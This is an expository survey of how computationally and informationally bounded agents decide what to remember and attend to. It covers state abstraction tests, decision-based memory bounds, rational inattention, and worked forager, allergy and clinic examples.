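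One set of experiments used cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule based on the states of each cell and its two neighbours. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Rule 15 produced little structure or noise. Rule 30 produced noise that the networks could not learn to predict. Rule 54 produced both noise and structure, and the networks kept improving with more training. All three rules have equally short descriptions, so this difference cannot be predicted from the length of the rule.

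A further experiment with rule 54 shows that a weaker agent can need a longer summary than a stronger one. With more computation, networks that predicted the final row directly learned more about the rule's moving patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, a network that worked through the updates in order did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. The exact rule is short, but only an agent with enough time can use it instead of a catalogue of patterns. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be unusual in natural data, where more computation normally reveals more structure.

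The order of the data also matters. A network can work out the final board of a chess game by following the moves if they come first, but if the board comes first, it has to infer the moves that led there. Putting the board first produced more noise and more epiplexity. After further training, the network that had learned from the board-first data did about as well on chess puzzles as the one trained on the moves-first data, and better at judging which side had the advantage. In a comparison of natural data, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact values of pixels.

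These results fit the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images, but epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for a given task. Rain in the forager's world might follow a pattern that takes a long program to describe, but learning it would not change the forager's decision loss. The theory also guarantees much less structure than the experiments found. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length.

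### Storing answers to save work

An agent that can run the generator still has to decide whether to keep the seed or the answers. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, provides a way to compare the two by measuring information and work separately. Work-bounded complexity, $K(w)$, is the length of the shortest extra input that lets a system reach a required level of performance with at most $w$ units of work. For a system that looks for a hidden $n$-bit string by testing candidates one by one, each bit it receives in advance halves the search, so

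$$K(w)=n-\lfloor\log_2 w\rfloor.$$

A forager that can test 2⁴⁰ seeds, about a trillion, would need to be given 88 of the seed's 128 bits. It might need fewer with a better search method.

Agents can also produce such help for themselves. In one of Sunehag's examples, a machine reads a growing string of bits and reports after each new bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. If it starts over every time, the $n$th report takes $n+1$ steps. If it keeps its last answer and its place in the string, each report takes two steps. Over 100 reports, that is 200 steps instead of 5,150. Storing the answer only saves this machine time, since it could reread the string. The bounded agents of Abel and colleagues cannot reread their history, so they would need the stored answer to do the task at all.

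Suppose the forager in the million-valley example knows the seed, and that running the generator for one valley takes 1,000 steps while looking up a stored side takes one. Half its visits are to 1,000 valleys near home. The last three columns give the total work in millions of steps, including the work of computing the stored sides in advance.

| What the forager keeps | Bits | 1,000 visits | 100,000 visits | 10 million visits |
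|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seed | 128 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| The seed and the sides of the 1,000 nearby valleys | 1,128 | 1.5 | 51 | 5,006 |
| The sides of all the valleys | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

Each choice uses the fewest resources for a different number of visits, but a deadline can override this comparison. If the forager has only 100 steps in which to choose a side, it can't compute the answers from the seed in time, so it has to compute them beforehand and store them.

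Sunehag gives a rule for when storing something pays. If it costs $C$ to set up and $\kappa$ per use of the system to maintain, and saves $\Delta$ each time on average, it pays after $H$ uses once

$$H(\Delta-\kappa)>C.$$

For the nearby valleys, $C$ is a million steps and $\Delta$ is 499.5. If the stored sides need no maintenance, keeping them saves computation overall from the 2,003rd visit. If maintenance takes 500 steps per visit, it never does. The rule is hard to apply because an agent seldom knows how often it will need an answer again, and working out what to store also takes computation.

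### A simple model that passes every test in a limited class

Limited computation also makes the agent's problem easier in one respect, because a model only has to be accurate in ways that the agent can check. Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a general theorem of this kind in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009). Let $g(x)$ be the true probability of some event in situation $x$, such as a predator being near. It may be as complicated as you like. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be any set of tests, each of which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every situation. Then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a model $h$ such that

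$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,(g(x)-h(x))]\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal{F},$$

and $h$ combines only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests from $\mathcal{F}$, however complicated $g$ is.

To see why so few tests are enough, suppose we start with $h=1/2$ everywhere. Whenever some test $f$ shows an error larger than $\varepsilon$, we add $\varepsilon f$ to $h$ or subtract it, whichever reduces the error, and cut off any values below 0 or above 1. Each correction lowers the average squared difference between $g$ and $h$ by at least $\varepsilon^2$. That difference is at most 1/4 at the start, so the process stops after at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, which is 25 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the tests are yes-or-no questions, $h$ can then be computed for any situation from the answers to at most 25 of them.

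Suppose the forager can see where the food is but not whether a predator is near. Foraging in situation $x$ earns $4-50g(x)$ on average, and hiding earns 0. If the forager uses $h$ instead of $g$ to estimate the payoff of any rule in $\mathcal{F}$ for when to forage, the estimate is off by at most $50\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the error could be 5, which is more than the 3.6 the forager would earn with perfect knowledge, so the model with 25 tests may be no help. With $\varepsilon=0.002$, the error is at most 0.1 and the rule that looks best under $h$ earns within 0.2 of the best rule in $\mathcal{F}$, but the limit on the number of tests rises to 62,500.

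The theorem does not guarantee that $h$ is right about any particular situation. If a pseudorandom generator determined when predators come, with even odds, a constant $h=1/2$ would pass practically every quick test chosen without the seed, although the true answer is always 0 or 1. Computing $h$ may also take more computation than running a single test, and an agent that can run any one test may be unable to run thousands before each decision. The most natural way to use the model is to forage whenever $h(x)$ is below 0.08, but that rule may itself be outside $\mathcal{F}$, in which case the guarantee does not cover it.

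Finding $h$ can be slow too, since each correction requires a test that exposes an error, and the theorem provides no quick way to find one. Finding the best partition of a set of situations can be hard for similar reasons. The guarantee is also an average over one distribution of situations, so if a forager moves to a region where different situations are common, its model may fail tests it used to pass.

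## When two situations can share one description

An agent that has to merge situations might merge only those that lead to the same future whatever it does or, less strictly, any that share the same best action, even if they have nothing else in common. The choice affects how much memory the agent saves and what it can still do with what it remembers.

### Five tests, from strict to loose

Researchers usually use a Markov decision process to define the tests for whether two situations can share a description. The process consists of situations $s$, actions $a$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking $a$ in $s$, and a probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that doing so leads to $s'$. The optimal value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and chooses as well as possible afterwards. In this total, rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$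 below 1 for each step into the future.

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared five tests for whether two situations can share one description. The 2022 dissertation *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* restates their definitions and theorems. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises what happens when an agent uses Q-learning, a standard way to estimate values by trial and error.

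| Test | What merged situations must share | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same future (bisimulation) | For every action, the reward and the chance of moving to each group | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| Same values under every policy | The value of every action, whatever policy the agent follows, provided it treats merged situations alike | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
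| Same optimal values | $Q^*$ for every action | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| Same best action and value | The best action and its $Q^*$ | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy, but the estimates may never settle |
| Same best action | The best action | Can go wrong | Can go wrong |

Li, Walsh and Littman proved that any grouping that passes one of these tests also passes every test below it. Looser tests therefore allow groups at least as large, and often larger.

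Written out, bisimulation requires that for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{s'\in G}T(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in G}T(s'\mid s_2,a).$$

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of what can go wrong when an agent merges two situations. The agent chooses $a$ or $b$ and arrives in one of two situations, which it merges. Choosing $a$ next gives a reward of 0 if its first choice was $a$ and 1 if its first choice was $b$. The reward depends on the first choice, which the merged description leaves out, so no single value is correct for both situations. The agent can only use an average, which changes with how often it makes each first choice.

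Such averages are harmless under the middle tests but can do harm under the loosest one. Suppose a forager at a fork can walk to a near clearing or a far one. Digging is the best action in both, but it yields a reward of 10 in the far clearing and 1 in the near one. The path to the near clearing also has a berry worth 1. The best plan is to go to the far clearing and dig, for a total of 10. A forager that has merged the clearings can still carry out this plan, because it digs in either. But if it has to work out the plan from its summary, both paths lead to "a clearing" with one average value, so the berry makes the near path look better. The forager goes to the near clearing and gets a total of 2. Requiring equal values as well would have kept the clearings separate. Walsh and colleagues note that an agent may still do well with the loosest test if it searches among whole policies instead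 of estimating values.

### What a looser test saves and what it risks

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the savings with a grid. The agent's situation consists of its X and Y position, plus a colour and a counter that can each take $d$ values. Two of the agent's actions are never worth taking. One advances the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and the other advances the counter, with a fixed penalty of 1.

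With $d=100$, there are 10,000 situations for every position. The test for the same optimal values lets the agent ignore the counter but not the colour, because the colour changes the cost of an action, though one the agent should never take. That leaves 100 situations per position. The test for the same best action and value lets the agent ignore the colour too, which leaves one situation per position. The loosest test also lets it ignore Y, but an agent that plans with X alone gets a worse policy.

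A change of goal can make discarded facts important. If the new goal is to reach a certain colour, an agent that still tracks colour only has to learn new values, while one that tracks only its position cannot represent the new task. Bisimulation offers more protection, but it also depends on the goal because it compares rewards. In this grid, it lets the agent drop the counter, which would be a mistake if rewards came to depend on the counter.

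Walsh and colleagues suggest solving several sample tasks first and keeping every feature that matters in at least one of them. This works if the samples resemble later tasks. They acknowledge that the agent may lack a feature it needs if there are few samples or the new task is unusual.

### Situations that are only nearly alike

Exact tests are of little use where no two situations are exactly alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out. They study tests that allow small differences. If the agent merges only situations whose optimal values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives the limit on the value it can lose as

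$$\frac{2\varepsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The limit is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, no policy can be worth more than 10, and the formula gives $200\varepsilon$. It therefore guarantees nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05.

Near-equality alone also doesn't define groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, a situation worth 1.04 can merge with one worth 1.00 or one worth 1.08, but the situations worth 1.00 and 1.08 can't merge with each other. Rounding every value up to a multiple of 0.05 does define groups and has a similar guarantee, but it separates 1.04 from 1.06 while merging 1.01 with 1.05, which are farther apart.

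Bisimulation has a graded version too. In Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, the distance between two choices is the difference in their rewards plus $\gamma$ times the distance between the situations they are likely to lead to. Rosas proves that the error in an agent's value estimates is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\big[\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}\big].$$

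The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving its simplified problem, and the abstraction error comes from the simplification. A coarse grouping adds little to the total error while the agent is still learning, so Rosas suggests refining the grouping once the learning error falls below the abstraction error.

### One good action for the whole group

If an agent only has to make one decision, merged situations need even less in common. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* proves exactly how little. Fix the question that the agent has to answer, and let $\Delta(h,a)$ be the value lost by taking action $a$ after history $h$ instead of the best action. A group $C$ of histories can share one memory state, with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on each of them, if and only if some action $a$ satisfies

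$$\Delta(h,a)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } h\in C.$$

An agent can use one memory state for a group of situations and never lose more than $\varepsilon$ exactly when some single action loses at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation in the group. The paper calls this the exact forgetting boundary. If there is such an action, the agent can take it whenever it is in that memory state. Conversely, an agent in one memory state takes one action, so if it never loses more than $\varepsilon$ on the group, that action meets the condition.

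The second step assumes that the agent does not choose at random. Suppose our original forager, with its three facts, knows that no predator is near but not where the food is. If it always picks the same side, it loses 3 when the food is on the other side. If it tosses a coin instead, it loses 1.5 on average wherever the food is. The paper rules out random choices because its language-model agents always give the same answer to the same input.

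A group of histories can be unsafe to merge even when every pair in it is safe to merge. Suppose an assistant has to order one of three dishes for a user with one allergy, which came up earlier in the conversation. A safe dish is worth 1 and an unsafe dish is worth 0.

| History | Dish with nuts | Dish with milk | Dish with shellfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to nuts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Allergic to milk | 1 | 0 | 1 |
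| Allergic to shellfish | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of these histories have a safe dish in common, so they can share a memory state without loss. No dish is safe in all three, so an assistant with one memory state will order the wrong dish for one of these users, but two states are enough to avoid this.

### How many states an agent needs

The paper defines the covering number $N_{\text{cov}}(\varepsilon)$ as the smallest number of groups the histories can be divided into so that, for each group, a single action loses at most $\varepsilon$ on every history in it. An agent with $K$ memory states can keep its loss to at most $\varepsilon$ if and only if $K\ge N_{\text{cov}}(\varepsilon)$.

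The packing number $N_{\text{pack}}(\varepsilon)$ gives a lower limit on the number of states the agent needs, and this limit is often easier to check. It is the size of the largest set of histories in which no two can share a state while keeping the loss on both to at most $\varepsilon$. If this set has more members than the agent has states, two of them must share a state, and any action the agent takes there loses more than $\varepsilon$ on at least one of them. The paper states the result for $N_{\text{pack}}(2\varepsilon)$, but the same argument works for $N_{\text{pack}}(\varepsilon)$ and gives a stronger limit. The limit can also be expressed in bits. If the set contains eight histories, keeping the loss within $\varepsilon$ on all of them requires a memory that holds at least $\log_2 8=3$ bits about which one occurred.

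The lower limit can be too low. In the dishes example, every pair of histories is compatible, so the packing number is 1, but the covering number is 2.

Finding the best grouping can be hard even for someone who knows every payoff. The paper proves that deciding whether $K$ states can keep the loss to at most $\varepsilon$ is NP-complete. The proof uses the set cover problem, which asks whether $K$ sets from a given list can cover a given collection of items. It treats each item as a history and each set as an action with payoff 1 for the items it contains and 0 for the rest. Histories can then share a state without loss exactly when one set contains them all, so $K$ memory states are enough exactly when $K$ sets cover everything. A fast method for finding the best memory would therefore give a fast way to solve set cover, 3-SAT and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.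 As of October 2026, the known algorithms for 3-SAT are far slower than that.

Finding the best grouping is difficult when there are many actions and many states. An agent with $K$ states uses at most $K$ different actions, and once those are chosen, the best grouping assigns each situation to the one that gives the highest reward there. With ten actions and three states, there are only 120 sets of actions to compare, however many situations there are.

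### The forager's best summaries

The forager with three facts has three actions. With two memory states it can use at most two of them, so it can compare three pairs of actions instead of 127 partitions. If it uses both sides and never hides, it can always forage where the food is, but the risk from the predator lowers its average payoff to $0.9\times4-0.1\times46=-1$. If it uses one side and hiding, it should hide when a predator is near and otherwise forage on that side. Food is there half the time, so the forager's average payoff is $0.9\times2.5=2.25$. The best two-state summary therefore records only whether a predator is near.

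| What the forager keeps | States | Bits | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Food side | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether it is safe with food on the left | 2 | 0.99 | 1.8 |
| Predator | 2 | 0.47 | 2.25 |
| Predator and, if there is none, food side | 3 | 1.37 | 3.6 |
| All three facts | 8 | 2.47 | 3.6 |

A forager that knows only where the food is does best to hide, so knowing the food's location is worth nothing by itself. Once the forager also knows about the predator, knowing which side the food is on is worth another 1.35. The value of a fact therefore depends on what else the agent knows, so the agent can't rank facts once and for all. Three states are enough to reach 3.6, because the forager doesn't need to know where the food is if it is going to hide. Knowing whether it is raining is still worth nothing, even to a forager with spare memory.

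The bounds from the previous section apply here if we measure the worst loss instead of the average. The worst loss is 4 with one state, 3 with two and 0 with three. Two states cannot do better than 3 because they must cover three situations: a predator is near, it is safe with food on the left, and it is safe with food on the right. Two of these must share a state, and whichever two do, the agent loses at least 3 in one of them. The packing bound as the paper states it would guarantee only that the loss is at least 1.5.

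### Describing the world or serving a decision

A descriptive criterion judges a summary by how well it represents the situation, regardless of what the agent will do. Mutual information is one such criterion, and it favors summaries that don't help the forager. A two-state summary can keep at most one bit. Of the 127 ways to divide the eight situations into two groups, 18 keep a full bit. These 18 have no value to the forager because the chance of a predator is 10% in both groups, so it always hides. The predator summary keeps less than half as much information, but the forager earns more with it than with any other two-state summary.

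Language-model agents often choose what to store or retrieve by how similar two pieces of text are. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* found that on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, similarity was a poor guide to whether two cases could rely on the same evidence, with a rank correlation of 0.103. Given one compatible pair of cases and one incompatible pair, the compatible pair would be the more similar one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Retrieval by description recovered 66% of the relevant evidence, while DeMem, the paper's own decision-based system, recovered 83%.

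The main argument for descriptive criteria is that they do not require a fixed goal. Suppose the forager later becomes thirsty and can set out a shell, which is worth 3 if it is raining and −3 if it is not. This option gains a forager 1.5 on average if it recorded whether it was raining, and nothing if it kept only the predator and the food side. An agent that has to summarise a conversation before it knows what the user will ask is in a similar position, since a summary built for one expected question could be useless for the next.

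But an agent with little memory still has to choose what to keep, even with a descriptive criterion. For a forager with only two memory states, rain and which side the food is on are equally good when measured in bits, so the criterion doesn't determine which to keep. Similarity between texts also depends on the measure used, and any measure gives some differences more weight than others.

Vereecken and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent's summary consists of predictions about "outcomes", features of the environment that can affect rewards in many tasks. For the forager, these might be finding food, being attacked and getting wet. The agent can then merge two situations if they lead to the same outcomes, whatever those outcomes are currently worth. Vereecken and colleagues prove that, with such summaries, a policy can carry over to a new task without loss, provided that in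 both tasks a fixed plan does as well as reacting to each situation. The policy also helps only in the parts of the new task whose summaries occurred in the old one. To get around this, they used the summaries to learn reusable skills from demonstrations, which sped up learning considerably in new tasks. Someone still has to decide which outcomes to include.

### What a limited agent could ever detect

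Another way to avoid choosing a goal is to merge only situations that the agent could never tell apart. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) develops this idea from a classic theorem about machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. In that theorem, two beginnings of a string are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same verdict for both. The number of equivalence classes is the number of states in the smallest machine that gives the right verdict on every string. For example, a machine that accepts only strings with an even number of ones needs two states, because it only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

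Nixon replaces continuations with controllers, which are simple programs that choose actions in response to observations. Each has at most $m$ internal states and runs until step $T$. For a given family $\Pi$ of controllers, two histories $h$ and $h'$ of the same length are equivalent if

$$P^{\pi}(\text{future observations}\mid h)=P^{\pi}(\text{future observations}\mid h')\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi.$$

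Unlike near-equality, this condition sorts histories into distinct groups, because if one history has the same future as a second, and the second has the same future as a third, then the first and third also have the same future. A model that merged histories from different groups would make wrong predictions for at least one controller. Every accurate grouping is therefore either this one or a refinement of it, so this is the only accurate grouping with the fewest groups. Equivalent histories also stay equivalent after the same new observation, so an agent can update its group after each observation without rereading its history.

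There can be more than one way to group situations based on decisions. In the dishes example, there are three equally good ways to divide the allergies between two memory states, and a user with no allergies could go in either state.

Nixon also proves that a smaller family of controllers gives the same grouping or a coarser one. With no limit on the controllers, the grouping is the one given by bisimulation. This fits the earlier point that pseudorandom valleys differ only for a forager that can run the generator.

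A standard test problem called Tiger shows how much the family of controllers matters. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can open a door or listen for a growl, which sometimes seems to come from the wrong side. Over four steps there are 31 possible histories, including unfinished ones. If each controller has one internal state and repeats the same action at every step, the histories form 11 groups, because only the number of growls from each side matters. If the controllers can follow a timetable, such as listening first and opening a door later, there are 16 groups. The exact test then merges all the finished histories, since nothing remains to be observed, but none of the 15 unfinished ones. Over ten steps, there are 56 groups for the controllers that repeat one action and 1,024 for those that can follow a timetable.

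A controller with a single internal state cannot store which of 1,024 groups it is in. The grouping covers every difference that some controller in the family could detect, which can be far more than any single controller could store. The timetable also relies on an outside clock that does not count towards the controller's memory, like the clock in Cover's four-state machine.

The grouping preserves the expected score for any goal that depends only on what the agent observes and does. If a forager can feel rain, and a wet day makes the next day more likely to be wet, the grouping would therefore distinguish wet days from dry ones, even though rain doesn't affect the forager's payoffs. The guarantee does not cover Tiger's usual payoffs, which depend on where the tiger is. Nixon also has no fast algorithm for finding the exact grouping. In the ten-step version of Tiger, planning with the exact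 grouping took about 1,200 seconds, compared with about one second with the original histories.

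## How limited attention is divided among sources of information

Memory states are one way to set a budget. Economists usually charge for information by the bit instead, in a theory called rational inattention. The agent may observe anything about its situation, in as much detail as it likes, but observations that reveal more cost more. The economist Christopher Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, let actions depend on observations only through a channel with a fixed capacity in bits. Many later models set a price $\lambda$ per bit and let the agent decide how many to buy. It then chooses the encoder that maximises

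$$\mathbb{E}[U(X,a)]-\lambda\, I(X;M),$$

where $X$ is the situation, $M$ the internal state and $a$ the action it takes in that state.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, give a reason for using mutual information to measure how much attention an agent uses. If the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each take the same amount of attention, the total it uses is, on average, roughly proportional to the mutual information.

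### Why some options never get considered

Matějka and McKay begin by noting that it is wasteful to have two internal states that lead to the same action, because the agent pays to tell them apart and then does nothing with the difference. The best encoder therefore has one state for each action the agent uses. Let $P(a\mid x)$ be the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $q(a)$ the probability of taking it overall. The agent's objective becomes

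$$\sum_x P(x)\sum_a P(a\mid x)\Big[U(x,a)-\lambda\log_2\frac{P(a\mid x)}{q(a)}\Big].$$

If we hold $q$ fixed and maximise for each situation separately, we get the choice rule

$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{q(a)\,2^{U(x,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b q(b)\,2^{U(x,b)/\lambda}}.$$

(Matějka and McKay use natural logarithms, so their version has powers of $e$.) The agent starts from how often it takes each action overall and shifts towards those with high utility in the current situation. Each extra $\lambda$ of utility doubles an action's odds, where $\lambda$ is the utility the agent gives up per bit of information. The agent almost always picks the best action when $\lambda$ is near zero, and does whatever is best on average when $\lambda$ is very large.

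The overall probabilities $q$ are also part of the solution. For every action the agent uses, they must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2^{U(X,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b q(b)\,2^{U(X,b)/\lambda}}\right]=1.$$

If this average is below 1 for some action, then $q(a)=0$ and the agent never chooses that action, even in situations where it is best. Its advantage in those situations isn't worth the bits needed to recognise them.

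Matějka and McKay's example is a traveller who can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, which is worth 1, or slow, which is worth 0. The train is always worth 0.5. If one bus tends to be fast when the other is slow, the traveller gains more by finding out which bus is faster than by comparing either with the train. Suppose the correlation between the buses is −0.31 and each bit of information the traveller acquires subtracts 0.28 from the value of the trip. The train is the best choice 17% of the time, when both buses are slow, but the traveller never takes it.

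If the options all look alike beforehand, $q$ is the same for each and the rule becomes the multinomial logit, a standard formula in economics for predicting choices. The logit has a well-known flaw. If people are indifferent between a train and a bus, the formula predicts that painting half the buses another colour will cut the train's share from a half to a third. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive traveller who knows the buses are otherwise identical treats them as one option, so the train's share stays at a half.

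### The forager's price per bit

The forager with three facts to track can now decide how much to observe. The table covers only non-random summaries and shows the forager's average payoff minus a penalty for each bit, at three penalty levels.

| What the forager keeps | Bits | Price 6 | Price 3 | Price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predator | 0.47 | −0.56 | 0.84 | 1.78 |
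| Predator and, if there is none, food side | 1.37 | −4.61 | −0.51 | 2.23 |
| All three facts | 2.47 | −11.21 | −3.81 | 1.13 |

Knowing about the predator takes 0.469 bits and adds 2.25 to the payoff, or 4.8 per bit. Knowing the food side too takes another 0.9 bits and adds 1.35, or 1.5 per bit. The forager therefore keeps no information if each bit it keeps reduces the payoff by more than 4.8. It keeps only information about the predator if the reduction is between 1.5 and 4.8, and information about both the predator and the food side if it is below 1.5. It never keeps information about rain.

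A random encoder can use bits more efficiently. Suppose the forager gets an all-clear on one in ten of the occasions when no predator is near, and never when one is. It forages on either side after an all-clear and hides otherwise. It earns only 0.225 on average, but uses 0.014 bits, so it earns almost 16 per bit. The signal carries little information because an all-clear only rules out a predator, which was unlikely anyway, and the absence of an all-clear means very little. With the best random encoder, the forager starts to acquire information once each bit reduces its payoff by less than about 20.8.

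At a price of 3, the choice rule makes the forager hide almost every time a predator is near, with about one mistake in 15,000. When no predator is near, the forager searches the right side 58% of the time and the wrong side 29% of the time, and hides 12% of the time. Mistakes are rarer when they would reduce the payoff more. This encoder earns 2.36 with 0.32 bits, a higher payoff with fewer bits than recording exactly whether a predator is near.

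### Splitting bits among several quantities

Many decisions depend on quantities instead of yes-or-no facts. Suppose a clinic orders three medicines every week. Demand for each follows a normal distribution, independently of the others, with variances of 16, 4 and 1, and the cost of an order is the square of its error. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of the smallest loss achievable with a given number of bits, shows that each bit spent on such a quantity can cut the remaining variance to a quarter. If $R_i$ is the number of bits spent on medicine $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ its variance and $w_i$ the weight of its errors, the clinic should minimise

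$$\sum_i w_i\,\sigma_i^2\,4^{-R_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i R_i=B,$$

where $B$ is the budget. The next small fraction of a bit always saves the most on the medicine with the largest remaining cost.

With one bit, the clinic should use it on the first medicine, which lowers that medicine's loss from 16 to 4, the same as the second's. With three bits, it should give one of the other two to each of these medicines, lowering both losses to 1. This split of 2, 1 and 0 reduces the total loss from 21 to 3, compared with 5.25 if each medicine gets one bit.

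Now suppose that errors about the third medicine are 64 times as harmful, perhaps because patients can't safely miss a dose. The initial losses are then 16, 4 and 64, and a one-bit budget should go entirely to the third medicine, even though its demand varies least. This reduces the total loss to 36, while using the bit on the first medicine would reduce it only to 72. If the budget isn't fixed and each bit instead adds $\lambda$ to the total loss, the clinic should ignore any medicine whose initial loss is below about $0.72\lambda$.

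These numbers measure mutual information, not physical storage. A clinic that records the answer to a single yes-or-no question about one medicine can reduce the variance for that medicine only to 36%, and getting close to 25% requires encoding many such quantities together. The calculation also depends on squared errors and normal distributions. Sims pointed out in *Rational Inattention* that economists had often assumed normally distributed uncertainty in problems where an agent could do better with another distribution.

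### Attending to combinations of facts

An agent may do better by observing a combination of facts than by observing any one of them. Suppose a clinic stocks two medicines that can replace each other, so it only has to order the right total. Demand for each varies independently with a variance of 1, so total demand has a variance of 2. One bit of information about the total leaves an expected squared error of 0.5. Half a bit about demand for each medicine leaves an error of 1, and a whole bit about demand for one of them leaves 1.25.

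Botond Kőszegi and Filip Matějka developed this idea into a theory of household spending in 2020. If two products are close substitutes, such as cinema and theatre tickets, a small change in their appeal should greatly change how a person divides money between them. The person benefits more from attending to the difference between the products than to total spending, and so behaves as if they had a fixed entertainment budget. If the products are complements, the total matters more, and the person may buy them in a fixed mix.

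Rational inattention places no limit on a person's ability to combine facts they already know. *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) adds this limit with a model in which a person can store any number of facts but can combine only a few at a time. In one example, an investor must decide whether to sell an asset this year or next. Five facts about income and tax rules together show that the total tax bill will be $160,000 if the investor sells this year and $155,000 if they wait. The investor knows all five facts, so no uncertainty remains and rational inattention cannot explain a mistake. But an investor who considers only the tax rate on the gain, which is normally the same in both years, would conclude that timing doesn't matter. The model explains errors like this one, where someone has the information they need but cannot work out what it implies.

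### A learning agent that pays for its own beliefs

The same trade-off can guide an agent that is still learning what its actions are worth. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reviews an algorithm called BLASTS, which Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2021. The agent represents its beliefs about the environment as probabilities, and its objective penalizes each bit of information about the environment that its actions reflect.

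1. It draws a number of possible environments from its beliefs.
2. It starts with a rule that gives every action the same probability in every environment.
3. It computes how often the rule takes each action on average across the environments. Then it multiplies this average by $e^{U/\lambda}$, where $U$ is the action's utility in a given environment, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It repeats this step a set number of times.
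4. It picks one of the environments at random and draws an action from the rule for that environment.

The agent updates its beliefs after seeing what happens, then starts again. The third step is Matějka and McKay's choice rule, which the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm applies repeatedly until the overall probabilities and the rule are consistent. Information theorists have used this algorithm since 1972.

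If there is no penalty on information, BLASTS reduces to Thompson sampling, a common way for agents to explore. A Thompson sampler draws one environment from its beliefs and takes the best action for it, so its probability of choosing an action equals the probability it assigns to that action being the best. It therefore keeps trying actions that probably aren't the best but might be. A positive penalty lets the agent give up on such actions when identifying the best one would take too much information.

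Arumugam and colleagues tested the algorithm on a choice among three options, or arms. The agent believes that the arms' average rewards are around −1, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The penalty is per nat of information (about 1.44 bits).

| Price per nat | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Explores like a Thompson sampler, which would choose the arms about 5%, 22% and 73% of the time |
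| 0.1 to 10 | Drops the first arm, then the second, until it always chooses the third |
| Above 10 | Spreads its choices again, until all three arms are equally likely |

In the middle range, the agent again ignores options that might be best. At high prices, it instead chooses almost at random because it stops computing too early. By the condition for ignoring an option, an agent with these beliefs should always choose the third arm at any price of 1 or more. Doing so earns 1 on average, while choosing at random earns 0, and neither uses any information. But the algorithm starts from equal probabilities, and at high prices each repetition of the third step barely changes them. At a price of 1,000, a hundred repetitions raise the odds of the third arm over the second to only about 1.1 to 1.

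Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, studied agents whose actions affect which situation comes next, unlike the actions in this test. These agents respond only to their latest observation and are penalized for the information that their actions carry about it. The best policy has the same form as Matějka and McKay's rule, but what is worth observing now depends on what the agent will do later. Fox and Tishby knew of no efficient way to find the overall best policy. They also found cases in which a policy that cycles replaces a fixed one, so the agent responds to the same observation differently at different steps.

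### Laboratory tests of the price per bit

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested the theory on students in New York. A screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the best choice depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted them, but very few did. The students' errors therefore mostly reflect how much effort they thought the reward was worth.

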